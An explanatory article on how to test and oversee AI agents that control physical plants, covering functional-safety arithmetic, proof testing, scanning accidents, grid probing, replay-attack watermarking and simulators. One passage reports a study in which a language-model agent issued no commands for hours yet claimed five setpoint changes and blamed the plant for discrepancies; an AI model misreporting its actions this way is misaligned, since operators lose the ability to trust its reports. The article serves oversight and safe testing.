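# Overseeing AI agents that control critical infrastructure when live testing is unsafe

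## What does it mean for an AI agent to control a physical process?

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the valves of a chemical plant. OT software has traditionally followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. In recent years some plant owners have begun to give part of the work to AI agents, which use a learned model to choose actions and carry them out. In 2023 the chemical company ENEOS Materials formally adopted a learned controller for a distillation column in Japan after a field test of almost a year, according to a joint announcement with its supplier Yokogawa (2023). In June 2026 Honeywell presented a platform for petrochemical control rooms whose agents make recommendations and take some decisions automatically. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell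 introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at the Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi.

AI agents that control physical processes can save energy and make up for a shortage of experienced operators. They can also overfill a tank or overheat a reactor, so the people responsible for the plant want evidence of how an agent behaves before they rely on it. Testing the agent on the live plant may cause the accident that the test was supposed to rule out. Most methods for avoiding this problem come from two older fields. These are the security of industrial control systems (the sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that run a process) and functional safety, which deals with protection that has to work when something goes wrong. A single water tank is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary of both fields.

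### One tank

In a simple water system, a pump fills a tank five metres high, a valve lets water out to the town, and a sensor measures the level. The operator wants the level to stay at three metres, a target called the setpoint. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in a cabinet near the tank, reads the sensor, subtracts the reading from the setpoint and changes the pump's speed to shrink the difference.

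In the simplest version, the correction is proportional to the error. Say the PLC adds 50 percentage points of pump speed for every metre of shortfall. If the level drops to 2.8 metres, the error is 0.2 metres and the pump speeds up by 10 percentage points. As the water rises, the error and the correction both shrink. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the standard US government handbook on the subject, calls this circle of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop. An actuator is a device that does the physical work, here the pump and the valve.

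The operator follows all this on a screen, called the human-machine interface, and can change the setpoint there. Loops can also be nested. A slower program might lower the setpoint to 2.6 metres when electricity is expensive, and the PLC's faster loop would then hold the water at that level. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

Suppose the level sensor sticks at 2.5 metres. The PLC would follow its rule and keep pumping until the tank overflowed. To prevent this, the tank has a safety instrumented system, with a second level switch at 4.5 metres, its own logic and its own means of cutting power to the pump. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state, one where the hazard is absent or contained. Its parts are separate so that a failure of the ordinary controls does not also disable the protection. Stouffer and colleagues note that these systems were historically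 physically separate from the rest of the control system, but that some newer designs communicate with it or share a device. This change matters a good deal once an AI agent is on the same network.

### The levels of a plant

Engineers usually describe the layout of an industrial network with the Purdue model, which numbers the network's layers from the equipment up. The tank's sensor, pump and valve are at level 0, and the PLC is at level 1. Level 2 holds the operator's screen and the supervisory software for this process. Level 3 holds systems for the whole site, such as the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks.

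*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts the uses of AI by these levels. It places predictive machine-learning models at levels 0 to 3. Some modern PLCs, for example, run small pre-trained models that flag anomalies or balance loads, and at level 3 a model may predict when a machine will need maintenance. It places large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It lists AI agents at those levels too, with improving business processes as the example.

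The scheme describes typical practice in December 2025, but some projects already fall outside it. Honeywell's agents, for example, deal with abnormal situations in a control room, which is level 2 work. Letting an agent act, rather than only analyse, is also partly a decision about where to allow access through the firewall. Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to set firewall rules that stop level 4 devices from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 and 0. An agent on the business network needs a way through that barrier to change the tank's setpoint, while an agent inside the plant network is already past it.

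### Three kinds of agent

The term "agent" covers very different kinds of software. One kind is a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually shifts towards those that bring higher rewards. For the tank, the reward might fall with every centimetre of error and every kilowatt-hour of pumping. After many simulated days of training, the controller is a function that turns sensor readings into a pump speed. The ENEOS controller works in roughly this way. Operators at one purification column had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to hold a level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored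 article.

Another kind is an optimiser that leaves the existing loops alone and changes their setpoints. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tried on the cooling plants of a university campus and a large commercial building. (Their training method also counts as reinforcement learning, so the kinds overlap. The difference lies in the job.) Every five minutes the agent takes in 50 measurements and considers about 100,000 possible combinations of 12 settings. A group of neural networks predicts the energy use of each combination, along with 24 quantities that have to stay within limits. The agent then discards any combination for which

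μ + ασ > u

where μ is the average prediction for the limited quantity, σ is the spread of the predictions across the networks, α is a caution factor and u is the limit. Take a water temperature that must not exceed 7 °C, a predicted 6.5 °C, a spread of 0.3 and a caution factor of 2. The sum is 7.1, so the combination goes, even though the average prediction was acceptable. From what is left the agent usually picks the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. Now and then it deliberately picks something more informative, to improve its data.

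The newest of the three kinds is a language model that calls tools. The model receives a text description of the plant's state and answers with a structured message that names a function and its values, such as "set pump speed" and "40 per cent". An ordinary program reads the message and carries it out. In one of the systems in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a component called the command handler translates these messages into calls over OPC UA, a common standard for communication between industrial devices, and ROS, a software framework for robots. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, given a few examples in its prompt, regulated a building's temperature as well as reinforcement-learning controllers did.

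Plants also use language models as engineering assistants. In November 2026 Siemens launched an agent that explains, checks and builds control logic for one of its control systems. Such an assistant does not run the process, but the logic it writes may later do so.

### Three degrees of authority

How much harm an agent can do depends more on what happens to its outputs than on what kind of agent it is. Agents that only give advice are at the low end. The chemical company Evonik uses a system at its Marl and Antwerp sites that recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard, and a human operator decides. The company reports using about six per cent less steam per unit of product in the first applications, so advice alone can be useful.

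An agent with more authority changes setpoints within limits, as in Luo and colleagues' trials. The building's management system checked each action and could modify it before passing it to the equipment, and conventional controllers did the rest. The agent handed control back to the building's ordinary program when no available action was safe, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Energy savings were roughly 9 and 13 per cent at the two sites.

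At the highest level of control, the agent commands equipment directly, as at ENEOS, where it moves the valves. In early 2022 it ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or an off-specification product, and Control Global reports more than four years of routine use since. The agent still works within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns are separate from it.

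Engineers call control closed-loop when the agent's outputs reach the equipment without a person approving each one, as in both the cooling plants and the ENEOS column. They differ in what happens when the agent fails. If the tank's agent can only choose setpoints between 2 and 3.5 metres and it crashes, the PLC keeps holding the last setpoint and the town notices nothing. If the agent sets the pump speed itself, it has replaced the PLC's loop, and after a crash the pump stays at its last speed while the town's demand for water changes. CISA and its partners urge caution with systems that directly influence control because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

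An agent's authority is also easy to change. At first, the ENEOS controller only made suggestions, which operators typed in. It was later given direct control. A plant can make this kind of change by altering a connection, without changing the model.

### Demands, failures and SIL bands

Whatever authority an agent has, the safety instrumented system is supposed to catch its worst mistakes, and the discipline of functional safety quantifies how well it does so. Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), an entry in the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as the part of overall safety that depends on units operating correctly in response to their inputs. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of a temperature sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor guards against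 the same hazard but doesn't count as functional safety, because it works without responding to any input.

An event in which the safety system has to act is a demand. For the tank, a demand occurs each time the water reaches the upper switch. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that the protection does not work at that moment, and engineers sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to it. These are the bands for functions that have to act only occasionally, as the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets them out from the international standard IEC 61508:

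| Level | PFD | Risk reduction (1 ÷ PFD) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The accident rate follows by multiplication:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD

An agent can make a plant more dangerous without disabling any safeguard, by causing the plant to rely on its safeguards more often. Suppose the tank's ordinary controls let the water reach the upper switch once in ten years, and the switch and its circuit have a PFD of 0.002, which is SIL 2. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. If an agent takes over the pump and lets the water reach the switch once a year, the safety system is unchanged and still SIL 2, but the expected overflow rate rises to once in 500 years, ten times as often.

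The multiplication also assumes that the cause of a demand does not disable the protection. If the agent can write to the safety system, or if the agent and the safety system depend on the same faulty sensor, the PFD of 0.002 does not apply to the demands that the agent or the sensor causes.

The 61508 Association's worked example shows how a PFD is calculated. The system protects against excess pressure with three pressure sensors (two must agree), duplicated electronics and two shut-off valves. The sensors contribute 0.000236 to the PFD, the electronics 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105, which is more than four fifths of the total. The total is about 0.00129, which is in the SIL 2 range and means the system cuts the risk by a factor of 777. Each contribution is calculated from a schedule of proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden faults, and from published hardware failure rates,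 which have no equivalent for a neural network that picks pump speeds.

### Why a plant cannot be treated like an office network

Information security programmes usually put confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has tampered with the data), then availability. For OT, Stouffer and colleagues put safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality. The tank makes the reason fairly clear. If the controls go down for an hour, the tank may overflow or the town may run out of water. A stranger reading the water level has little immediate effect, although plant data can help someone plan an attack.

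This rules out several common practices in ordinary computing. An office can restart a misbehaving server, but operators often cannot stop and restart a continuous process without affecting production, and owners may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Disconnecting a suspicious program makes sense on a business network, but in a plant that program may be holding a valve in position. Stopping the pump prevents overflow, but it causes a water shortage if the pump stays off long enough.

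### The central difficulty

An engineer can work out on paper what the tank's proportional rule will do at any water level, because the rule is one line of arithmetic. Engineers cannot do this with learned models. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that their agent's settings stayed within bounds, but they found it impossible to guarantee the same for the resulting temperatures and flows, which stayed within bounds only if the networks' predictions were right. Language models are even harder to predict. CISA and its partners point out that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs, and that it is often difficult to understand why a model answered as it did.

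When people cannot predict from a machine's design how it will behave, they normally test it. The cooling agent learned this way. Its developers retrained it daily on the latest data from the live building, and some of its actions were experiments. That was defensible because the buildings could tolerate small violations of the limits, which a chlorine plant cannot.

Normal operation does not fill the gap either, because it seldom produces the conditions that matter. Evonik says that historical data from its own plants covers only a fraction of the possible states, and that some have never occurred. The dangerous states are mostly missing from the data because operators work to keep the plant out of them. To find out on the real tank what the agent does when the water is at 4.4 metres and the level sensor has stuck, someone would have to fill the tank to that level and make the sensor stick.

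## How can equipment be tested while a plant keeps running?

Engineers have tested equipment on running plants for decades, because a shutdown valve that has stood open for four years may no longer close. Several of their methods would suit an AI agent with little change, but some of their tests have gone badly wrong.

### Accidents caused by a query

Active probing means sending signals, queries or commands into a system to see how it responds, while passive monitoring means observing the signals the system already produces. A common active probe on an office network is a ping sweep, in which a program sends every address a short message requesting a reply and lists the addresses that answer.

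Duggan (2005), in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes two ping sweeps on industrial networks. One network controlled robot arms nine feet long. During the sweep, an arm whose controller had been on standby swung 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be standing out of reach. The other sweep was meant to produce an inventory of the devices in a chip factory. It froze a system that controlled production, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of wafers. In Duggan's third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network. They strayed into a part connected directly to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

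A ping can disrupt control equipment even though it contains no instruction to move or stop anything. Control equipment stays in service much longer than office computers, so its processors are old and easy to overload, and its networks are slow. Its software may have handled only the few kinds of messages that normal operation produces, and Duggan points out that sloppy programming can go unnoticed for years under those conditions. An AI agent with network tools could cause the same kind of accident without issuing a command, just by querying nearby devices to find out what is there.

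Duggan recommends less intrusive ways of getting the same information. A tester can read the address tables in network switches, listen to passing traffic, or trace the cables by hand. Testers can search for security weaknesses on a duplicate system. Operators should know about any test on the live system, and if manual control is possible, people who can do it should be present.

### One relay in 38

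For years, much of the case against active scanning rested on those three incidents. Helms, Salazar and colleagues surveyed the literature for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems* (2017) and found that most papers reporting such problems cited Duggan. An incident database dated two of the cases to 1998 and the third to 2004. So the team and two other national laboratories tested active scanning on 38 devices across three test beds. The devices included protective relays, power meters, PLCs and a few units with designs from as early as the 1980s. The scans ranged from mild ones, which energy companies already used on live systems, to deliberately aggressive ones.

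The one device that failed was a protective relay, which opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault on a power line. Under an aggressive scan, it stopped communicating over its network port until someone switched it off and on again. The cause was hard to find. Fifty scans of one port locked the relay up, but 71 scans of the same port in a repeat test did not. After further tests, the team found that scanning two particular ports in succession reliably caused the failure. Two of the old devices ran the same operating system as the relay without trouble, which made the operating system a less likely cause.

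Helms and colleagues concluded that active scanning does not deserve its "extremely negative reputation" and is unlikely to harm the safety of energy systems. Whether one failure in 38 is reassuring depends on how many devices a site has. If each device fails independently with a probability of 1/38, then for a site with 100 devices

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (37/38)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

and the expected number of failures is between two and three.

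This figure is rough. It rests on a single failure, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.07 to 14 per cent, which puts the chance of a failure somewhere on the site between 6 per cent and near certainty. The mild scans caused no failures, so an owner who used only those would face better odds. The figure also assumes that devices fail independently, which is doubtful because sites tend to buy the same model in bulk. That makes a scan without any failure more likely, but if the model has a flaw, one scan may silence dozens of relays at once. A busy device may also have less capacity to spare for unexpected messages, and the team scanned only eight devices near full load, all from one manufacturer.

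Helms and colleagues also make a better argument for scanning. An attacker will probably scan the network, so if a scan can make a device fail, its owner should want to find that out first, away from the live process.

Passive scanning can't completely replace active scanning. A passive scanner detects only the messages that pass the points where it is installed, and there are seldom many such points because the equipment costs money. It also misses devices that are present but silent. But it runs continuously and shows which devices talk to each other, while an active scan captures a single moment. Helms and colleagues recommend constant passive scanning with occasional active scans. Passively monitoring an AI agent has a similar limit, because observing normal operation, for however long, doesn't show how the agent would respond to an emergency.

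### Testing protection that normally does nothing

Safety instrumented systems have this problem all the time. The tank's upper level switch could have been broken for a year without any change on the operator's screen. Some faults are obvious, and automatic diagnostics detect others. Plants rely on periodic proof tests to find the rest.

The arithmetic is short. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance that one has occurred by time t after the last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as it is small. It climbs from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval between tests. The average is the probability of failure on demand:

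PFD = λT / 2

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, work through an example of a safety function with 1.6 hidden dangerous failures per million hours. Testing it every year gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.007, which is in the band for safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2). Testing the same equipment every two years doubles the PFD to 0.014, which lowers its rating to SIL 1.

A technician can run a proof test without creating the hazard by feeding a false signal into the sensor's input and watching whether the system reacts. For the tank, however, the correct reaction is to cut power to the pump, which few plants want during normal operation. On the sensor side, owners can get around this by installing more sensors than they strictly need. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, describes a pipeline protection system with three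 pressure sensors and two-out-of-three voting. The system shuts the line only if at least two sensors register high pressure, so one broken sensor can't block a shutdown or cause one.

Voting also makes room for testing. The technician puts one sensor in bypass, so that the logic ignores it, and tests it with a false signal while the other two stand guard. The price is a temporary loss of protection. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of being dead when a demand comes, independently of the others. With all three in service, the vote fails if two or more are dead:

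3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With one sensor in bypass, if the logic requires both remaining sensors to agree, a single dead sensor blocks the shutdown, and the probability that the shutdown fails rises to about 0.02, nearly 70 times as high. If the logic requires only one of them, that probability falls to 0.0001, but a single false reading will stop the plant.

Even the worse arrangement is tolerable for a short time. If the tests take four hours per sensor per year, the plant spends 12 of its 8,760 hours in that condition, and the average probability over the year rises by about 9 per cent. If the technician forgets to remove the bypass, the probability stays at 0.02 until someone notices. A careless test can also miss a failed sensor. Raising all three signals together would trip the system even if one sensor were dead, which is a good reason for Green and Bell's rule that a proof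 test should cover every voting combination.

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists reasons why proof tests miss failures in practice. Some parts cannot be tested in the usual way while the process runs. Testing others would expose workers to toxic or flammable material. Testing would also destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions.

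### Closing a valve part of the way

The shutdown valve at the end of the chain is usually the hardest part to test on a running plant. Modern sensors and safety controllers detect many of their own faults, but Kriescher notes that shutdown valves have no such diagnostics built in. Closing one completely may stop the plant. Wu, Zhang and colleagues write in *Reliability modeling of subsea SISs partial testing subject to delayed restoration* that full closure also strains the valve and that reopening it can be dangerous.

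Many plants therefore use partial-stroke tests. The valve moves through perhaps 5 to 20 per cent of its travel and returns, and the flow hardly changes. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* shows how much this helps, using invented failure rates for a valve that has to close in an emergency:

| Failure | Rate per year | Does a partial test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid does not release the air that holds the valve open | 0.005 | Yes |
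| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other unknown failures | 0.006 | No |
| Total | 0.016 | |

The plant shuts down every four years, and only then can anyone test the valve completely. Without partial tests, the PFD is

0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032

With a partial test every three months, the failures that it can find add up to 0.009 per year and now stay hidden for three months at most. The remaining 0.007 still wait for the four-year shutdown:

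(0.009 × 0.25 / 2) + (0.007 × 4 / 2) = 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015

So the partial tests cut the PFD by more than half. Running them more often would achieve very little, because even hourly partial tests would reduce the first term almost to zero but leave the second at 0.014. All these values are still in the SIL 1 band. To reach SIL 2, the owner would have to reduce the second term, for instance by shutting down for a full test every two years, which would bring the total to about 0.008.

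Most of the floor comes from one row of the table. The "other unknown failures" account for 0.012 of the 0.014.

Testing real valves is more complicated than the example suggests. A partial test can't establish whether the valve would close fully, close fast enough, or leak once shut. The test can also create risks. Some plants limit the movement with a mechanical stop, and the valve cannot perform an emergency shutdown while the stop is in place. In other designs an operator holds a switch until the valve moves, and holding it too long may shut the plant down. Experts disagree about how many dangerous hidden failures even a full test reveals. For one common type of full-closure test, Kriescher found published estimates ranging from 35 to 90 per cent. The simple formula also assumes that an old valve fails no more often than a new one, but Wu and colleagues expect the failure rate of subsea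 valves to rise as they wear.

An agent that causes more demands also undermines this calculation. HSE restricts its formulas to equipment that faces no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands per test interval. For a valve with a full test every four years, that means at most one demand every two years. One demand in ten years is within this limit, but one a year exceeds it, and the formula then no longer supports the calculated PFD of 0.015. At that rate, a failed valve is likely to be needed in a real emergency before the next full test reveals the fault.

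### Small signals on a live grid

A partial-stroke test disturbs the plant slightly to learn something that watching alone would not reveal. Power engineers do the same on a much larger scale. On the grid of western North America, groups of generators hundreds of miles apart can swing against each other, sending power back and forth between regions every one to five seconds. The swings normally die away. If they don't, lines and generators may disconnect one after another, and poorly damped swings contributed to the break-up of this grid in 1996. Engineers therefore want to know how strongly the grid damps the swings on a given day, and whether their simulation models predict this damping accurately.

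Random changes in demand constantly cause small oscillations in the grid, and engineers can estimate the damping by watching them. Trudnowski, Pierre and colleagues (2008), in *WECC Dynamic Probing Tests*, found that such estimates were often not accurate enough, and that they became much more accurate when engineers added a small signal of their own. The signal travels over the Pacific DC Intertie, a long direct-current line that ends in southern California. According to Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025), operators vary the power on the line by up to 20 megawatts in either direction for 20 minutes while it carries more than 1,000 megawatts, a change of 2 per cent at most. Hauer, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2009), in *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests*, reported that such probing roughly doubles the grid's natural noise,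 with negligible interference to its operation. The 2025 plan also includes a blunter method, which is to switch on a 1,400-megawatt braking resistor for half a second.

The engineers can use such a faint signal because they know exactly what they put in. They repeat the 100-second pattern 12 times. The grid responds in much the same way each time while the random noise differs, so averaging the 12 rounds shrinks the noise by a factor of √12, or about 3.5.

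Bonneville, a federal agency that runs much of the grid in the US Northwest, has carried out similar tests every year since 1999. According to the test documents, a test may start only if the grid is within its normal limits, no unusual oscillations are visible and the damping exceeds a stated minimum. Before the main signal, the operators change the power on the line by 20 megawatts up and then down, for ten seconds each, to check that the line delivers the change they request. The test director suspends the test if, among other things, it coincides with a peak in the operators' workload. A disturbance anywhere on the grid ends the test at once.

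Chemical engineers face the same conflict when they measure how a process responds to its controls. According to theory, they should run long experiments with strong signals, which Rivera, Braun and Mittelmann (2002), in *Constrained Multisine Inputs for Plant-Friendly Identification of Chemical Processes*, call "plant-hostile". The plant's own engineers would prefer no disturbance at all. In a "plant-friendly" experiment, engineers compromise by limiting how far and how abruptly the inputs and outputs may move, then looking for the most informative signal within those limits.

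Rivera and colleagues build their signals by adding up sine waves of different frequencies. Shifting where each wave starts changes the shape of the sum but not its energy at each frequency, so the signal keeps most of its usefulness. In a simulated process, an older method of choosing the starting points produced a signal whose largest single step was 1.10 units, and their own method reduced this to 0.52. The input had to range somewhat more widely, from ±0.76 to ±0.96, but the total swing of the output barely changed (1.38 units before, 1.39 after). In the water tank, the pump would make gentler moves, the level would vary about as much as before, and the engineer would learn about as much.

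### A new controller on the same line

The most useful precedent for AI agents is probably a trial in which a new automatic controller controlled some of the power on the Pacific intertie. *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, which aimed to damp the grid's swings by adjusting the flow on the line in response to live measurements. The trial called for caution because an attempt in the 1970s had damped one swing and destabilised another.

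The team started with the controller disconnected, sending test signals down the line to measure how the grid responded. In September 2016 they connected it and, over two days, raised the cap on its output from 35 megawatts to 50 and then 125. They had scheduled an unattended run for 2017 but cancelled it to leave more time for simulations. In the summer of 2018 the controller ran unattended for a month, with its output capped at only 25 megawatts and a supervisory program meant to keep it from ever making the damping worse.

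The measurements with the controller disconnected showed that it was safe to continue, and also let the team calculate how strongly the controller might react before it became unstable itself. The limit was a gain (the strength of its reaction to a given error) of about 28, in their units. They set 14 as the highest prudent value and recommended 9 to 12. The highest gain they tried on the real grid was 21, so they found the limit without having to reach it. When they connected the controller, the measured response was very close to the calculated one.

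That worked because the line and the grid respond almost linearly to such signals. A 40-megawatt signal produces about twice the response of a 20-megawatt one, so engineers can calculate the effect of a large signal from the effect of a small one.

### Checking that the readings are live

Small signals can also reveal whether sensor readings are accurate. In a replay attack, an intruder records a day of normal readings and plays them back while harming the process. The operator and the agent both see a normal plant, so the agent may keep making decisions that would suit normal conditions while a tank overflows.

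A defence known as watermarking adds a faint random signal to the commands and keeps it secret from the sensors. If the readings are honest, they must contain traces of it. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025), which applies the method to road traffic, introduces it with a simple system of this form:

next reading = a × last reading + b × (command + secret signal) + noise

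The defender knows a, b, the command and the secret signal, and can therefore predict each reading up to the noise. If the readings are live, the average squared error of these predictions equals the known variance of the noise. Suppose this variance is 4 square millimetres for the tank's level, and the secret signal normally adds 1. Live readings then give an average squared error of 4. A recording gives 6, because it contains yesterday's secret signal while the prediction includes today's, and each of the two signals adds 1 to the error. The ordinary commands make no difference if the controller calculates them from the same replayed readings. A second check leaves the secret signal out of the prediction, so live readings should give an average squared error of 5.

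*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) explains why a dishonest sensor cannot easily get round this. The sensor can't separate the secret signal from the natural noise, so it can't forge readings that contain the right traces of the signal. A stronger secret signal makes forgeries easier to detect but disturbs the process more. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem and show how to find the best signal even when the plant's parameters (a and b in the equation) have to be learned while the plant runs.

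If an AI agent controls the plant, a separate program would have to add the secret signal after the agent issues each command. The check would then test whether the readings the agent receives are true, but not whether the agent responds to them sensibly.

### What an agent has in common with a valve

Almost the same method as in the grid trials would work for the tank. The agent could start by choosing setpoints between 2.95 and 3.05 metres for 20 minutes on a quiet night, with the PLC still running the pump, an operator standing by, and written conditions for starting and stopping. If that goes well, the limits can widen. A modest test like this would catch many of the mistakes likely in a new installation, such as confused units, a reversed sign or late commands, while the five-centimetre limit on setpoint changes keeps their effects small.

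It would reveal much less about how the agent behaves near the top of the tank. Schoenwald and colleagues could extrapolate because their system was close to linear. A neural network may not be, and a language model certainly isn't. An agent that responds smoothly between 2.95 and 3.05 metres may behave quite differently at 4.4, and no formula can predict the second behaviour from the first. Partial-stroke tests also rely on a physical connection between the tested range and the rest. The first fifth of a valve's travel uses the same solenoid, spring and shaft as the remainder, so a valve that starts to move will often finish.

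The calculations behind proof testing apply even less well to an agent. Engineers have named three ways that HSE's valve can fail and quantified the remainder. No such list exists for an agent, and nearly all of its possible failures belong in the row for unknown failures, the row that kept the valve's PFD from falling. The coverage of a proof test is the rate of dangerous hidden failures it reveals divided by the total rate of such failures. Experts' estimates for valves already differ by a factor of more than two, and nobody knows the total rate for an agent.

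The formula λT/2 also assumes that failures appear at random over time, so that equipment is as good as new after a test and repair. A flaw in a trained model is present from the first day but causes a failure only when the model gets a particular input, much as the relay failed only when someone scanned two ports in the wrong order. Repeating the same test every week would not find such a flaw. It makes more sense to vary the tests, and to repeat the old ones whenever someone retrains the model or changes its instructions.

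Testing one part in bypass applies rather better to AI agents. A waterworks with three parallel pumps could let the agent run one of them while ordinary controllers run the other two and make up for its errors, if those two have enough capacity. An engineer could also treat the agent like a sensor in bypass by disconnecting its outputs, leaving the PLC in charge, and feeding the agent false readings. The readings could simulate a tank at 4.4 metres with a stuck level sensor while the real water stays at three. The engineer would then see the agent's first response. Seeing what it would do next requires a model of the tank, because the false readings have to change in response to the agent's first command, as a real tank's would.

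## What can simulators and test rigs show about an agent?

A model of the tank can be very small. If the tank has a floor area of 20 square metres, then

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time / 20

with flows in cubic metres per hour. Suppose the pump delivers 60 and the town draws 50. The level then rises by half a metre an hour. An engineer can now run the emergency that nobody wants to create in the real tank: start the water at 4.4 metres, freeze the sensor reading at 2.5, and let the agent act. If the agent changes nothing, the water reaches the upper switch at 4.5 metres after 12 minutes. An agent that also receives the flow readings has that long to work out that water is accumulating although the level reading stays the same. A computer can repeat the exercise thousands of times overnight with different levels and demands.

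A program like this is called a simulator. A digital twin is a simulator of one particular plant, kept up to date with that plant's data, although people use the term loosely.

### From a desktop model to real controllers

CISA and its partners recommend that operators start on infrastructure built for testing, where they can repeat low-fidelity tests quickly, and then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware. They recommend continuing the tests in production only after these stages.

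The tank equation is about as low in fidelity as a useful test can be, but it is good at exposing crude mistakes, which language models still make. *RestoreBench* (2026) asks models to repair 46 simulated power-grid states for which the power-flow calculation finds no solution. Failed attempts included malformed outputs, invalid actions and timeouts, all of which a desktop simulation can reveal.

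Testers have to record the commands an agent issues, not just grade its written answers, because its account of its actions can be wrong. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports live runs in which a language-model agent adjusted real air-conditioning equipment. In one run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its responses reported five setpoint changes. For four of them, it gave values it said it had read back from the equipment. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

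A virtual controller is a program that runs a PLC's logic on an ordinary computer. CISA and its partners say that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't need to be modelled. The engineer can use one to check whether the agent writes to the right address, whether the PLC rejects values outside its range, and whether another program is changing the same setpoint. A virtual controller may not reproduce flaws in the real device's electronics or built-in software. For example, a protective relay froze when Helms and colleagues scanned two ports in succession, but a virtual copy might have kept running.

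A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real PLC to a simulated process. A computer generates the signal that the level sensor would send, reads the PLC's pump command, and calculates the next level. The engineer can pull out a network cable, restart the PLC halfway through a command, or let the agent query the controller until it slows down.

A rig with the real network and the real model also measures how long the agent takes to respond, including when the model's servers are busy. In a pure simulation, the tester has to assume a response time. In one published example, a simulated chemical plant receives the agent's action about three minutes after the alarm. The tank's level would fall by 2.5 centimetres in that time, but some processes need a faster response.

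Even the best rig contains only the process behaviour that somebody has programmed into it. If the real valve has begun to stick and the simulated one moves freely, connecting real controllers to the rig will not reveal the difference. A rig also usually won't reproduce an operator changing a setpoint by hand without telling anyone. Some of these problems appear only in production. CISA and its partners allow agents into production after "sufficient" testing elsewhere, but do not specify how much testing is sufficient.

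### Checking the simulator against the plant

Engineers usually check a simulator against a stretch of the plant's records that wasn't used to build it. They start the simulator from the recorded level and feed it the recorded pump speeds and town demand. The simulated level should then follow the recorded one.

The length of the comparison greatly affects how accurate a simulator appears. Suppose the simulator overstates the pump's flow by 1 per cent, which is 0.6 cubic metres an hour. If the engineer resets it to the recorded level every minute, the error in the level never exceeds half a millimetre. If it runs freely for a day, the error grows to 72 centimetres. The free run is the fairer test because each of an agent's decisions builds on earlier ones.

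Small deliberate signals, like those used on the western North American grid, give better data than records of smooth operation, but they never bring the system near its dangerous states. Suppose the real tank narrows to 10 square metres above the four-metre mark, while the simulator uses 20 throughout. The simulator would still match every record taken between 2.6 and 3.4 metres. With 10 cubic metres an hour accumulating, the simulated water takes an hour to rise from 4 metres to the upper switch, but the real water takes half an hour. An agent that needs 45 minutes to correct the fault would pass in the simulator and fail in the plant. Drawings would show the narrowing, but probably not a corroded valve or a half-blocked pipe.

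Even when the records include an upset, a simulator's average error can hide a large error during it. If the simulator is wrong about the water level by 50 centimetres during the only 20 minutes of the year when the water stood above 4 metres, and by 1 centimetre the rest of the time, its average error for the year is only 1.002 centimetres. Engineers therefore need to score upsets separately, but they have few or no records of most kinds. CISA and its partners say that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in data for AI in plants, and advise drawing on operators' knowledge.

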